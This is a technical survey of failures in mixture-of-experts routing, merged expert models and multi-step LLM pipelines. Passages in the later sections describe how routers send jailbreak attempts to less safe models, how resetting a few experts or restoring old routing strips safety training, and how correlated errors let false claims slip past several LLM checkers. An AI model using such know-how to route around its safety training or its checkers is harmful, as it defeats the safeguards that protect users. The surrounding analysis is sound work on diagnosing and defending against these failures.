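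Even perfectly balanced totals can hide a router that makes the same choice for every input of a given kind. Suppose half the tokens are medical text and half are code, and the router sends each token to the more probable of two experts, A and B. At first, A is more probable for both kinds of text and receives everything. A bias in favour of B then divides the odds of choosing A by six:

| | Medical: A / B | Code: A / B | Tokens sent to A / B |
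|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bias | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| After the bias | 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% | 50% / 50% |

The totals are now equal, but every medical token goes to A and every code token goes to B. The bias also hasn't made the router any better at distinguishing medical text from code. The odds of choosing A were 2.25 times as high for medical text as for code before the change, and they still are. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any bias that applies equally to all inputs.

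A team can see such patterns by recording each expert's share separately for each kind of input. For each kind, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between its shares and the average shares, then average these sums over all kinds. The result is 0 if the router treats every kind alike and 1.5 if four kinds of text each go entirely to their own expert, although the total load is equally balanced in both cases. In a small model trained on news text, a balancing penalty raised the average number of experts that led for at least one class from 2.8 to 3.7, but this measure barely changed (0.27 without the penalty and 0.24 with it).

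A high value isn't a fault by itself, because it may reflect useful specialisation. One test is to replace the router with a fixed rule based only on the kind of text. If the system does just as well, routing texts of the same kind differently adds nothing. Li likewise cautions that a low coefficient of variation doesn't show that the experts have specialised usefully.

### Routers that drift to the strongest model

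Routers that choose among whole models can collapse too. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routing methods send most questions to the best model at a given cost. The cause must be partly different, because the models are usually frozen and don't improve when they receive more questions.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a collection of questions with the recorded answers and costs of 11 models. As the budget per question rose, several routers ended up sending nearly every question to GPT-4, the strongest model. An ideal router, which always picks the cheapest of the models that answer a question best, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

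The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) attributes this pattern to near-ties. A router predicts a score for each model and picks the highest, so when two models are almost equally good, a small prediction error can change the choice. But random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. Lai and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the scores, and the router chose the more expensive model in about half of the ties. When they also gave stronger models a small fixed advantage, that share rose to 79.3% on RouterBench.

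They then looked for such an advantage in trained routers by splitting each score into the model's average over all questions and the part specific to the question. One type of router, based on regression, chose the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time. With only the averages, it did so 98.6% of the time, and with only the question-specific parts, about half the time. The router had mostly learned which model is better in general. It behaved similarly on its training questions, so unfamiliar questions can't be the main explanation.

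Lai and colleagues' router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each question and to put the cheaper one first when two are equally good. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's overall quality at 89% of the cost of using that model for every question, compared with 98% for the best competing router. Most of this gain seems to come from the ranking, since removing the preference for cheaper models in ties raised the cost only from 89.1% to 89.3%.

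Routers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can collapse even more completely. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) found that one such router, Router-R1, sent 98.02% of its calls over nine benchmarks to a single Llama model with 70 billion weights, and no more than 0.92% to any other model. The paper's own method sent 44.5% of calls to its most-used model. On a set of question-answering tests, it also raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.4% and lowered the cost from 51.8 to 38.4 cents.

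Although its choice of model had collapsed, Router-R1 still beat a rule of always asking the largest model, which scored 33.8%. This is probably because Router-R1 can break a question into steps and call a model several times.

A router that stops calling a model also stops learning what that model can do. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how nearly all the work can go to one agent that is slightly above average. To prevent this, *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026) adds a reward for varied choices, which keeps the router trying different models early in training.

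Routing doesn't always collapse, however. In *E³-Orch* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the cheaper model's share of calls from 59% to 75% on a set of maths problems and lowered it from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks.

### Routers that drift to the cheapest model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) found a collapse in the opposite direction. They trained three routers to choose among four Gemma models of different sizes. For each training question, the correct choice was the smallest model whose answer received full marks from an automatic judge. This was the smallest of the four models for 79.3% of the questions.

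All three routers were right on about 79% of test questions, the same score as always choosing the smallest model. Two of them never correctly chose a larger model, and the third almost never did. Garg and Sagtani report 621 cases in which a router chose too small a model and one in which it chose too large a model. When they replaced the information about each question with random numbers, accuracy was still 79.3%, so the router had learned nothing useful from the questions.

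These errors can be serious. The smallest model answered 42.9% of medical exam questions correctly, and the largest answered 83.3%. The router sent the smallest model a question about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed baby needed. It answered "Rickets", which is a disease that the supplement prevents. Two of the larger models answered correctly.

Garg and Sagtani then retrained a router so that each of the four choices carried equal weight. It now used all four models, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. They take this as evidence that the task can be learned. The evidence is weak, because the router identified the right model in 47%, 13%, 9% and 55% of cases for the four sizes. That averages 31%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

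The training labels were also unreliable. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest model chose the right option 82.1% of the time, but the judge gave full marks to only 58.3% of its answers. A router trained on such labels learns too little about when the larger model is worth its cost. A team should therefore check the labels against known answers before trying to fix the router.

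This collapse is an inherited fault, since a test of the router alone can reveal it. The test has to report how often the router correctly chooses each model and compare the router with always using one model, because varied choices alone are weak evidence of good routing. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that used all ten of its models and sent no more than about 32% of questions to any one. When its developers removed all information about the question, it always chose the same model, so the full router was clearly responding to the questions. But rewording a question could still change its choice, and the developers name this as the main thing to improve.

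Cost and accuracy figures can also miss safety problems. The survey of model routing cites a benchmark in which routers that sort questions by category sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models and simple questions to the strongest one. Testing whether the strongest model refuses harmful requests would not reveal this, so the team has to send such requests through the router and record which model answers each one.

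## Building one model from separately trained experts

Engineers normally train a router and its experts together on pooled data. That isn't possible if a hospital and a law firm each want to contribute an expert but can't share their files. A developer who wants to improve one skill may also have to repeat the whole run, which is expensive. Since 2024, researchers have published three methods for joining separately trained experts, and the second and third each address a weakness in the one before.

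All three recipes rely on the structure of a transformer layer, where attention moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. Each expert has its own feed-forward part, and all the experts share one attention part.

### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and took three steps:

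1. Make three copies of the model and train them separately on maths, code and Wikipedia.
2. In each layer, place the feed-forward parts of the three copies and the original model side by side as four experts. Average the attention weights and everything else.
3. Add a router and train the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

The third step is needed because each expert was trained with its own copy's attention, so after the averaging no expert receives quite the input it was trained on. The finished model averaged 47.9 over a range of tests, compared with 40.7 for the original. A method that kept the same specialists as whole models and averaged their predictions scored 43.4, though it also had no joint training.

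In a shorter trial, freezing the experts during the third step barely changed the average score. The joint training therefore seems mainly to repair the shared layers and train the router. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), which describes a toolkit for building such models, reports that training the router alone takes less compute but is slightly less accurate.

Another short trial gave a clear example of routing collapse, a coherence failure. Without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert. The code specialist alone had solved 31.7% of the HumanEval coding problems, but the combined model solved only 19.5%. Load balancing raised this to 27.4% but lowered the score on school maths problems from 34.6% to 29.8%. The average over five tests was nearly the same either way (34.6 and 34.7).

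### FlexOlmo: training against an anchor

Branch-Train-MiX lets people train experts separately, but its third step still trains the combined model on all their data pooled together. Shi and colleagues tried the method with only public data in that step. The combined model scored 16.8 on maths, while the maths specialist alone scored 50.4. Shi and colleagues concluded that freely trained experts drift too far from each other, and from the original model, to be joined without further training on the pooled data.

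The FlexOlmo recipe limits the drift while the experts are being trained. Each data owner builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the same public model. The owner freezes one copy, the anchor, along with the attention layers, and trains only the other copy and its part of the router. Because nobody changes the attention layers, they don't need to be averaged later. Each new expert also learns to produce outputs that work when blended with the anchor's.

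In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 46.7 without any training after assembly. Leaving out the training against an anchor lowered the average to 38.8 and the maths score from 51.5 to 19.3.

The router also has to combine parts that the owners train separately. FlexOlmo gives each expert i a router embedding rᵢ, a list of numbers that roughly describes the expert's subject. It starts as the average of the embeddings of 1,000 documents from the owner's data, and the owner adjusts it while training the expert. For a token with internal representation x, the expert's score is the dot product rᵢ · x, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. An engineer assembles the router by stacking the embeddings as the rows of a table, and can remove an expert by deleting its row.

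The weakness of this method is that each owner compares their expert only with the anchor. Suppose a token from a medical report gets a score of 1 for the anchor, 2 for the hospital's expert and 3 for the law firm's. The hospital's training went well, since its expert scores higher than the anchor on medical text. The law firm had no medical text, so nothing in its training discouraged the high score. When an engineer joins the experts, the medical token goes to the law firm's expert, which has the highest score.

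Shi and colleagues try to prevent this with a negative bias bᵢ. An outside expert now beats the anchor only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_anchor · x.

With a bias of −1.5, for example, the expert's score must exceed the anchor's by more than 1.5. The bias is meant to make each expert train on a narrower set of tokens that clearly belong to its subject, so that it takes fewer tokens that belong to other experts. If both outside experts have the same bias, it doesn't change which of them scores higher, so any improvement in choosing between them has to come from the training.

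Removing the bias lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8. The test used only 100 questions per subtask, so a difference this small could be noise. The evidence for the anchor is much stronger.

Owners can also pick public documents that resemble their private ones, and an engineer can train the assembled router on those public documents. This training raised the average to 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data reached 51.5 with about twice the computation, but only 46.3 with the same amount. Keeping the data apart therefore lowers quality somewhat if computation is plentiful.

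### BAR: adding skills to a finished assistant

FlexOlmo works for pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, calls tools and refuses dangerous requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) found that freezing all the shared layers doesn't work at this stage. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 because it couldn't learn the special tokens that mark a function call. It scored 46.4 when the token embeddings and output layer were unfrozen. The frozen model didn't improve in reinforcement learning on maths.

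Their recipe, BAR (short for Branch-Adapt-Route), keeps the frozen anchor expert but releases the shared layers in stages:

- During mid-training, which is further pre-training on text about one subject, all the shared layers stay frozen.
- During fine-tuning on example answers, the token embeddings and output layer can change.
- During reinforcement learning, all the shared layers can change, including attention.

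An engineer averages the shared layers that have diverged, then trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples from each subject. The owners therefore have to share a small sample of their data, which FlexOlmo doesn't require.

Morrison and colleagues added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to an assistant with 7 billion parameters. The overall score averages seven categories, including knowledge and reasoning, which are not in the table.

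| Method | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Weight merging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Weight merging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
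| Full retraining | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

Merging failed severely, producing a model that scored 6.5. Mid-training probably changed the weights too much for averaging to work, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that DARE failed after continued pre-training.

BAR's lead over Branch-Train-MiX is less robust. The 17.8-point gap in code scores adds 2.5 points to the average across seven categories, slightly more than the whole lead of 2.4. Branch-Train-MiX was better at maths and tool use. Morrison and colleagues also say their version of Branch-Train-MiX trained only the router after assembly, whereas the original recipe trained the whole model. The comparison suggests that BAR's experts are easier to combine with little further training, but it doesn't show how BAR would compare with the full Branch-Train-MiX recipe.

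### Do the experts interfere with each other?

Morrison and colleagues conclude that "experts do not interfere with each other". They added the experts one at a time:

| Experts joined to the anchor | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Maths, code | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Maths, code, tools | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
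| Maths, code, tools, safety | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each skill stayed close to the level it reached when its expert was added. Upgrading one expert also had little effect on the other skills. Switching to a better code expert raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points, while the scores for maths, tool use and safety each fell by less than half a point.

Chat is the exception, with a score that fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 38.7 in the combined one. Most of this loss was present before the experts were combined, since the four experts scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat when tested separately with the anchor. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, which suggests that the new training data causes part of the loss.

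The model also inherited a fault from the safety expert. Before that expert was added, the model responded properly to 98.8% of a set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Afterwards it responded properly to 88.0%, almost the same as the safety expert's own 88.4%. The safety average still rose by 19 points because most of its tests use harmful requests.

The best candidate for a coherence failure is a fall in the score on competition maths problems, which is hard to see in the maths average because that also includes easier school problems. As the other experts were added, the competition score fell from 40.0% to 31.6%, while the school score rose from 75.8% to 80.8%. The size of the fall is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports competition scores of 36.8% for the maths expert and 33.4% for the full model, a loss of only about three points.

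### How many experts have to run

Those results come from a model that runs all five experts on every token. The router only sets each expert's weight, so it can't leave out the one that is needed. Morrison and colleagues also trained and tested the router with fewer active experts.

| Active experts | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
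| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

With three or fewer active experts, the maths score is no better than the initial model's 23.6. The maths expert and the anchor had scored 55.8 as a pair, so two well-chosen experts are sufficient, but the router evidently doesn't select that pair often enough. Averaging the shared layers can't be the main cause of the low scores, because the model with five active experts also uses averaged layers.

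Safety hardly depends on the number of active experts, perhaps because every expert had learned to refuse to some extent. Even the maths, code and tool experts scored between 75 and 79 on safety. A refusal test therefore can't detect the loss of maths ability, so a company that reduces the number of active experts to save computation has to retest every skill.

FlexOlmo needed four of its eight experts before its score on a general knowledge test levelled off. A model whose experts are trained together from the start can need a much smaller share. *EMO* (2026) describes one such model, which comes close to its full performance on a given task with 12.5% of its experts. Ai2, the research institute behind FlexOlmo and BAR, also built EMO.

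### When safety depends on particular experts

A mixture-of-experts model can score well on safety even if some of its experts are still unsafe. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, though their models had not been assembled from separately trained experts. After ordinary safety training, one model responded safely to at least 99% of a set of jailbreaks. When the researchers restored the routing from before the training, the figure fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the improvement had come from sending harmful requests to different experts, and the training had only partly fixed the experts that used to answer them.

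Liang and colleagues then repaired the relevant experts directly, after which restoring the old routing caused a drop of only 4 to 6 percentage points. But the repair was concentrated in a small part of the model. Resetting the 10–15% of experts in each layer that mattered most lowered the rate of safe responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%.

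Routing can also change unintentionally. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data shifted the routing of harmful requests, and that harmful answers increased as it shifted. Liang and colleagues' restoration experiment shows that routing can cause harmful answers, though the correlation alone doesn't prove that it did so here.

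This matters for assembled models because their owners expect to add and remove experts. BAR's router needs retraining after every such change. BAR's safety scores held up in the published upgrades, but a different expert or router could give a different result. Removing an expert can be more obviously risky. BAR scores 94.0 on safety with its safety expert and 74.9 without it, so an operator who drops that expert to save memory also loses many of the model's refusals.

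### What the successful choices cost

The frozen anchor does the most to keep experts compatible, but it also ties them to one version of the base model, so replacing BAR's anchor currently means retraining every expert. An advantage of FlexOlmo's stricter freezing is that deleting an expert removes all the weights trained on its owner's data, whereas in BAR some of what the expert learned remains in the averaged shared layers.

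Each expert's fine-tuning data also had to include general examples. A maths expert fine-tuned only on maths scored 15.7 on chat and 43.2 on safety. Adding general examples raised those scores to 40.9 and 72.7, and raised its maths score as well. Every owner therefore has to devote part of the training to skills outside their own subject.

Full-size experts take up a lot of memory. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced most of FlexOlmo's experts with small adapters that approximate the difference between each expert and the anchor. The best version had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion, and its average benchmark score was 47.18 instead of 45.46. They chose the adapter sizes using results from the same benchmarks, so some of that gain may come from the selection. Even so, the experts seem to have contained much unnecessary capacity. Tasks that required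 reasoning needed larger adapters than tasks that mainly required knowledge.

Pirchert and colleagues also tested each expert together with the anchor, whereas Shi and colleagues had tested experts alone. Testing the pair gives better evidence about the expert, because the owner trained it with the anchor and the assembled model will use the two together. But this test can't show whether the router will choose that expert over another outside expert.

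Someone also has to decide in advance what each expert is for. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) names this as a limitation of FlexOlmo, because the division into experts is only as good as the categories people choose. A hospital's billing records, for example, could belong with medicine, law or finance, and the owners of those three experts may each train theirs to handle such records.

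## Chaining models and tools in a pipeline

The steps of a pipeline exchange finished outputs, such as a search query, a set of documents or a draft answer, while the experts inside one model exchange lists of numbers that people can't easily read. Engineers can record or replace what passes between two steps, which makes failures easier to trace. They can also estimate in advance how often the whole chain will fail.

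### Drawing up an error budget

To set an error budget, a team decides what failure rate it can accept for the whole system and divides that rate among the steps. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time, which means failing about once in 200 runs instead of once in 20.

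Checks can help a team stay within the error budget. If a check after each step catches and repairs four out of five errors, each step's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. Any correct outputs that the checks spoil also count against the budget.

The 60% figure depends on the steps failing independently. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if all ten steps fail on the same difficult requests, but only 50% of the time if no two steps fail on the same request. To find out where a chain falls in this range, a team has to run all the steps on the same requests and record which steps fail on each one.

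### Checkers that miss the same mistakes

When steps fail on the same requests, the chain as a whole fails less often, but a second checker becomes less useful. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that two checkers miss, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors get past both. If the misses correlate at 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% get past both. The second checker then catches 45% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%.

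*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. Each model judged whether the same claims were true. The errors in their yes-or-no answers had an average correlation of 0.25. A pair of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, or 13.3% after correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

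Pairing models from different families helped very little. When the researchers read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team needs to measure the pair it plans to use.

A team without labelled test data can still find some shared errors by showing both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

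Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli took the most common answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

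*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, while the best of them scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models.

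A team can't work out how often all its checkers will fail together from pairwise correlations alone. Suppose checkers A and B each miss half of all errors, independently of each other, and checker C misses an error exactly when A and B both miss it or both catch it. Any two of the three are independent, but all three miss 25% of errors, twice the 12.5% that full independence would give. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar gap in practice. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% estimated from their pairwise correlations.

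### Failures at the interface

An error budget covers mistakes that a step makes by itself, but not cases where one step produces a good output and the next step misreads it.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose document search broke in this way. A scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, but nobody updated the model that converted users' questions. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but their average similarity to the question fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. The old and new embedding models produce lists of the same length by default, so checking only the format would probably not have revealed the mismatch.

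A warning can also get lost between steps. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, give the example of an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop for a contractor, and the search finds rules about employees but very little about contractors. If the search step passes on only the text it found, the language model isn't warned that the search found little about contractors. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, says that later steps and human reviewers often take confident wording as a sign that the answer is right and skip their own checks.

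A confidence score passed between steps in a pipeline can mean different things at each step. A search step may give a passage 0.9 because it closely matches the question, and a later step may treat the score as a 90% chance that the answer is correct. Xia and colleagues therefore suggest recording what a score is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and which decision it is meant to support.

A step may also depend on the mistakes of the one before it. Suppose a scanner drops the decimal point from prices, so that $12.50 becomes 1250, and the next step divides every price by 100. If someone repairs the scanner, the next step will turn $12.50 into 12.5 cents.

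In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when one part of a pipeline improves. Their system captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for the photograph's contents, a language model turned the words into candidate sentences without access to the photograph, and a reranker chose the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one step at a time, then ran the remaining steps on the corrected version. Other workers judged the resulting captions for 1,000 photographs.

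| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Candidate sentences | 59.3% |
| Final choice of sentence | 73.6% |
| All three steps | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse overall. The difference is only about seven photographs, so it could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed that word, the caption described a person instead of the bear, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses.

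Such cases show that improving one part can worsen the whole, but they had little effect on the average. Correcting the three steps separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting them all together gained 29.1. The experiment was still useful to the system's designers, who had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker.

### Measuring how a change spreads

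Correcting outputs by hand shows which step to improve. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) instead measured how strongly each step reacts to changes in earlier steps. It recorded the output of every step in more than 8,200 runs of two business assistants in everyday use and a public question-answering pipeline.

For each pair of runs on the same request, they calculated the distance between the two outputs at each step, using a method suited to the type of output. For example, two different categories have a distance of 1, while the distance between two texts depends on how much their meanings differ. They then divided the distance at a later step by the distance at an earlier one. If a search query differs by 0.2 and the list of documents it finds differs by 0.4, the ratio is 2, and the search amplifies the change. A ratio below 1 means that the later step reduces the change.

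In all three pipelines, the step that wrote the final answer absorbed most of the variation in the documents it received, with ratios of output change to input change of about 0.3. Earlier steps were more likely to amplify changes. In one assistant, which rewrote the user's question before searching, the average ratio between those two steps was 1.13, but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank, and a few grew substantially, some about sevenfold.

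Some of the large ratios overstate amplification, because a later step can also vary by itself. In the public pipeline, a model writes a search query, reads the results and writes a second query. The ratio between the two queries was 3.2, but the second query differed by 0.28 on average even when the first stayed the same, compared with 0.31 over all pairs of runs. Most of that variation therefore seems to start in the second query.

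Nilayam and Nayak also deliberately changed steps in one of the assistants. They swapped the rewriting step's instructions, flipped categories such as whether a question needed a web search, or made the system treat the information it already had as sufficient, so it skipped the search for more. They then reran the later steps and compared the new run with the original, recording whether the values had changed, whether the system had taken a different path and whether any step had run a different number of times.

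When Nilayam and Nayak repeated requests without changing anything, the path differed in 12.9% of pairs. When they swapped the rewriting instructions, it differed in 37.5%. They conclude that the new instructions caused the increase, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The runs with new instructions used 115 requests selected for being already close to a change of path, so some of the increase may come from that selection. The public pipeline has no branches, and its path never changed.

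A seemingly trivial difference in a plan can send the pipeline down a different path. After the rewriting instructions changed, the assistant's plan typically differed by only about 0.01 overall, but one category had changed, and that category determined which step ran next. A test that scored the plan's overall similarity to an expected plan would have passed the changed plan.

The measurements also exposed two practical problems. In the other assistant, a step that reordered search results varied more than any other, but most of that variation did not affect the next step's output. The developers removed the reordering step and report better and faster answers, though they give no figures for quality. In the first assistant, three steps seemed to produce outputs far from the expected ones because their tests were out of date. Someone had raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to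 20 without updating the tests.

### What goes wrong in production

Paul and Nandy's nine-day search failure comes from a collection of 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI parts. They took 97 incidents from public reports on 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' private records. They sorted these into 23 failure modes in five groups:

- retrieval, such as an outdated search index (38 incidents)
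- generation, such as false statements based on poor documents (31)
- tools, such as slow responses that hold up other requests (29)
- orchestration, the software that decides what runs next, such as endless retries (28)
- integration, such as mismatched data types (24)

In 51% of incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong outputs. Teams took 4.2 days on average to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

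The percentages describe this collection and may not apply to pipelines in general. The collection includes only incidents with a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an urgent alert to an engineer. This excludes failures that nobody noticed or explained, so silent failures are probably more common than the figures suggest. The open-source incidents also come disproportionately from two popular frameworks, and the private ones come from only a few organisations. Not every incident is a coherence failure, since a slow tool, for example, may have been just as slow before anyone connected it to the pipeline.

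At least one of the incident descriptions is doubtful. According to Paul and Nandy, passing a threshold of 0.85 between Python and TypeScript programs changed it to 0.85000000000000001, which made an exact comparison fail and silently dropped 23% of results. Both languages normally store those two values as the same number, so the comparison should have succeeded. Rounding does cause such errors, but something else must have happened here.

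To test possible protections, Paul and Nandy built a six-part pipeline and injected one fault for each of the 23 failure modes. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each protection.

| Protection | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, stops calling a part and sends later steps a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 parts on average instead of 3.8 |
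| Quality gate | Checks an output before passing it on | Caught 73% of silent declines in quality |
| Isolation | Gives each part its own memory, connections and usage limits | Faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |

These protections may work less well against unfamiliar faults. The researchers proposed them in response to the same 23 failure modes they injected, and running one fault 100 times shows little about how a protection would handle a different one. For example, their quality gate rejected retrieved documents with an average similarity below 0.62. It would have caught the fall to 0.41 in the search incident but would miss a fall to 0.65. Paul and Nandy also don't say how often the gates rejected good outputs, which a team would need to know for its error budget.

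With at least three protections, the test system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this comparison is weak, because many teams already retry failed calls after increasing delays. They tested only one pipeline and ran no experiments in live systems. The results are good evidence that these protections can contain known faults, but the exact percentages shouldn't go into another system's safety case.

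### Finding the step that failed

Even if a protection keeps a failure from spreading, someone has to find out which step to repair. Researchers have tried to automate this task, called failure attribution, with language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs in which people marked the responsible step. The usual target is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, where the final step reports five matching films instead of six, the target is the earlier step that overlooked a film in the table that the search step had retrieved.

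Current models that only read the record find the exact step that caused a failure in about half of cases at best. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models were right on 43–52% of short records, which average nine steps, and 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. These percentages correspond to only 63 short and 28 long records, so small differences between models mean little.

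A model that misses the exact step often comes close. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that, on software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that, in data pipelines, agents usually search in the right direction but stop about one step short of the cause. They did worse when the data had changed silently than when a test had failed, because they had no obvious symptom to start from.

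Tracing how information moves between steps helps find the faulty one. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used the outputs of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and how later steps used it. With three different models, this method found the exact faulty step in 49–53% of the 184 Who&When records, compared with 39–44% for the best of seven other methods.

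The same method was right 76–80% of the time on 300 records from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), that collection was built by taking successful runs and inserting a single error into each. Inserted errors can be much easier to spot than natural ones, so this result doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step without seeing any other step. It found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs for two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro.

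On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained on these labels, did slightly better on natural errors (54.5%) than on inserted ones (48.1%), so inserted errors don't inflate every method's score. But until someone tests a method on natural failures from similar systems, a team should expect its accuracy to be closer to 50% than to 80%.

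An engineer can check a suspected step by correcting its output and rerunning the rest of the pipeline, as Nushi and colleagues did. But *SIRCA* (2026) points out that an improved final result often doesn't show whether the step caused the error or only passed it on. If step 3 misreads a number and step 5 copies it, correcting either step's output fixes the final answer. The engineer therefore also has to compare each step's output with its input. In this example, step 5 copied its input correctly, so step 3 needs the repair.

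With a coherence failure, this comparison may not find any faulty step. In the search incident, the new index and the old question encoder each worked correctly, and replacing either with a version that matched the other would have restored the search. An attribution tool that has to select one step will still select one, and an engineer who trusts it may spend days looking for a defect in a part that works. If every step has handled its input correctly, the engineer should look for an assumption that two steps don't share, such as which model produced the embeddings.

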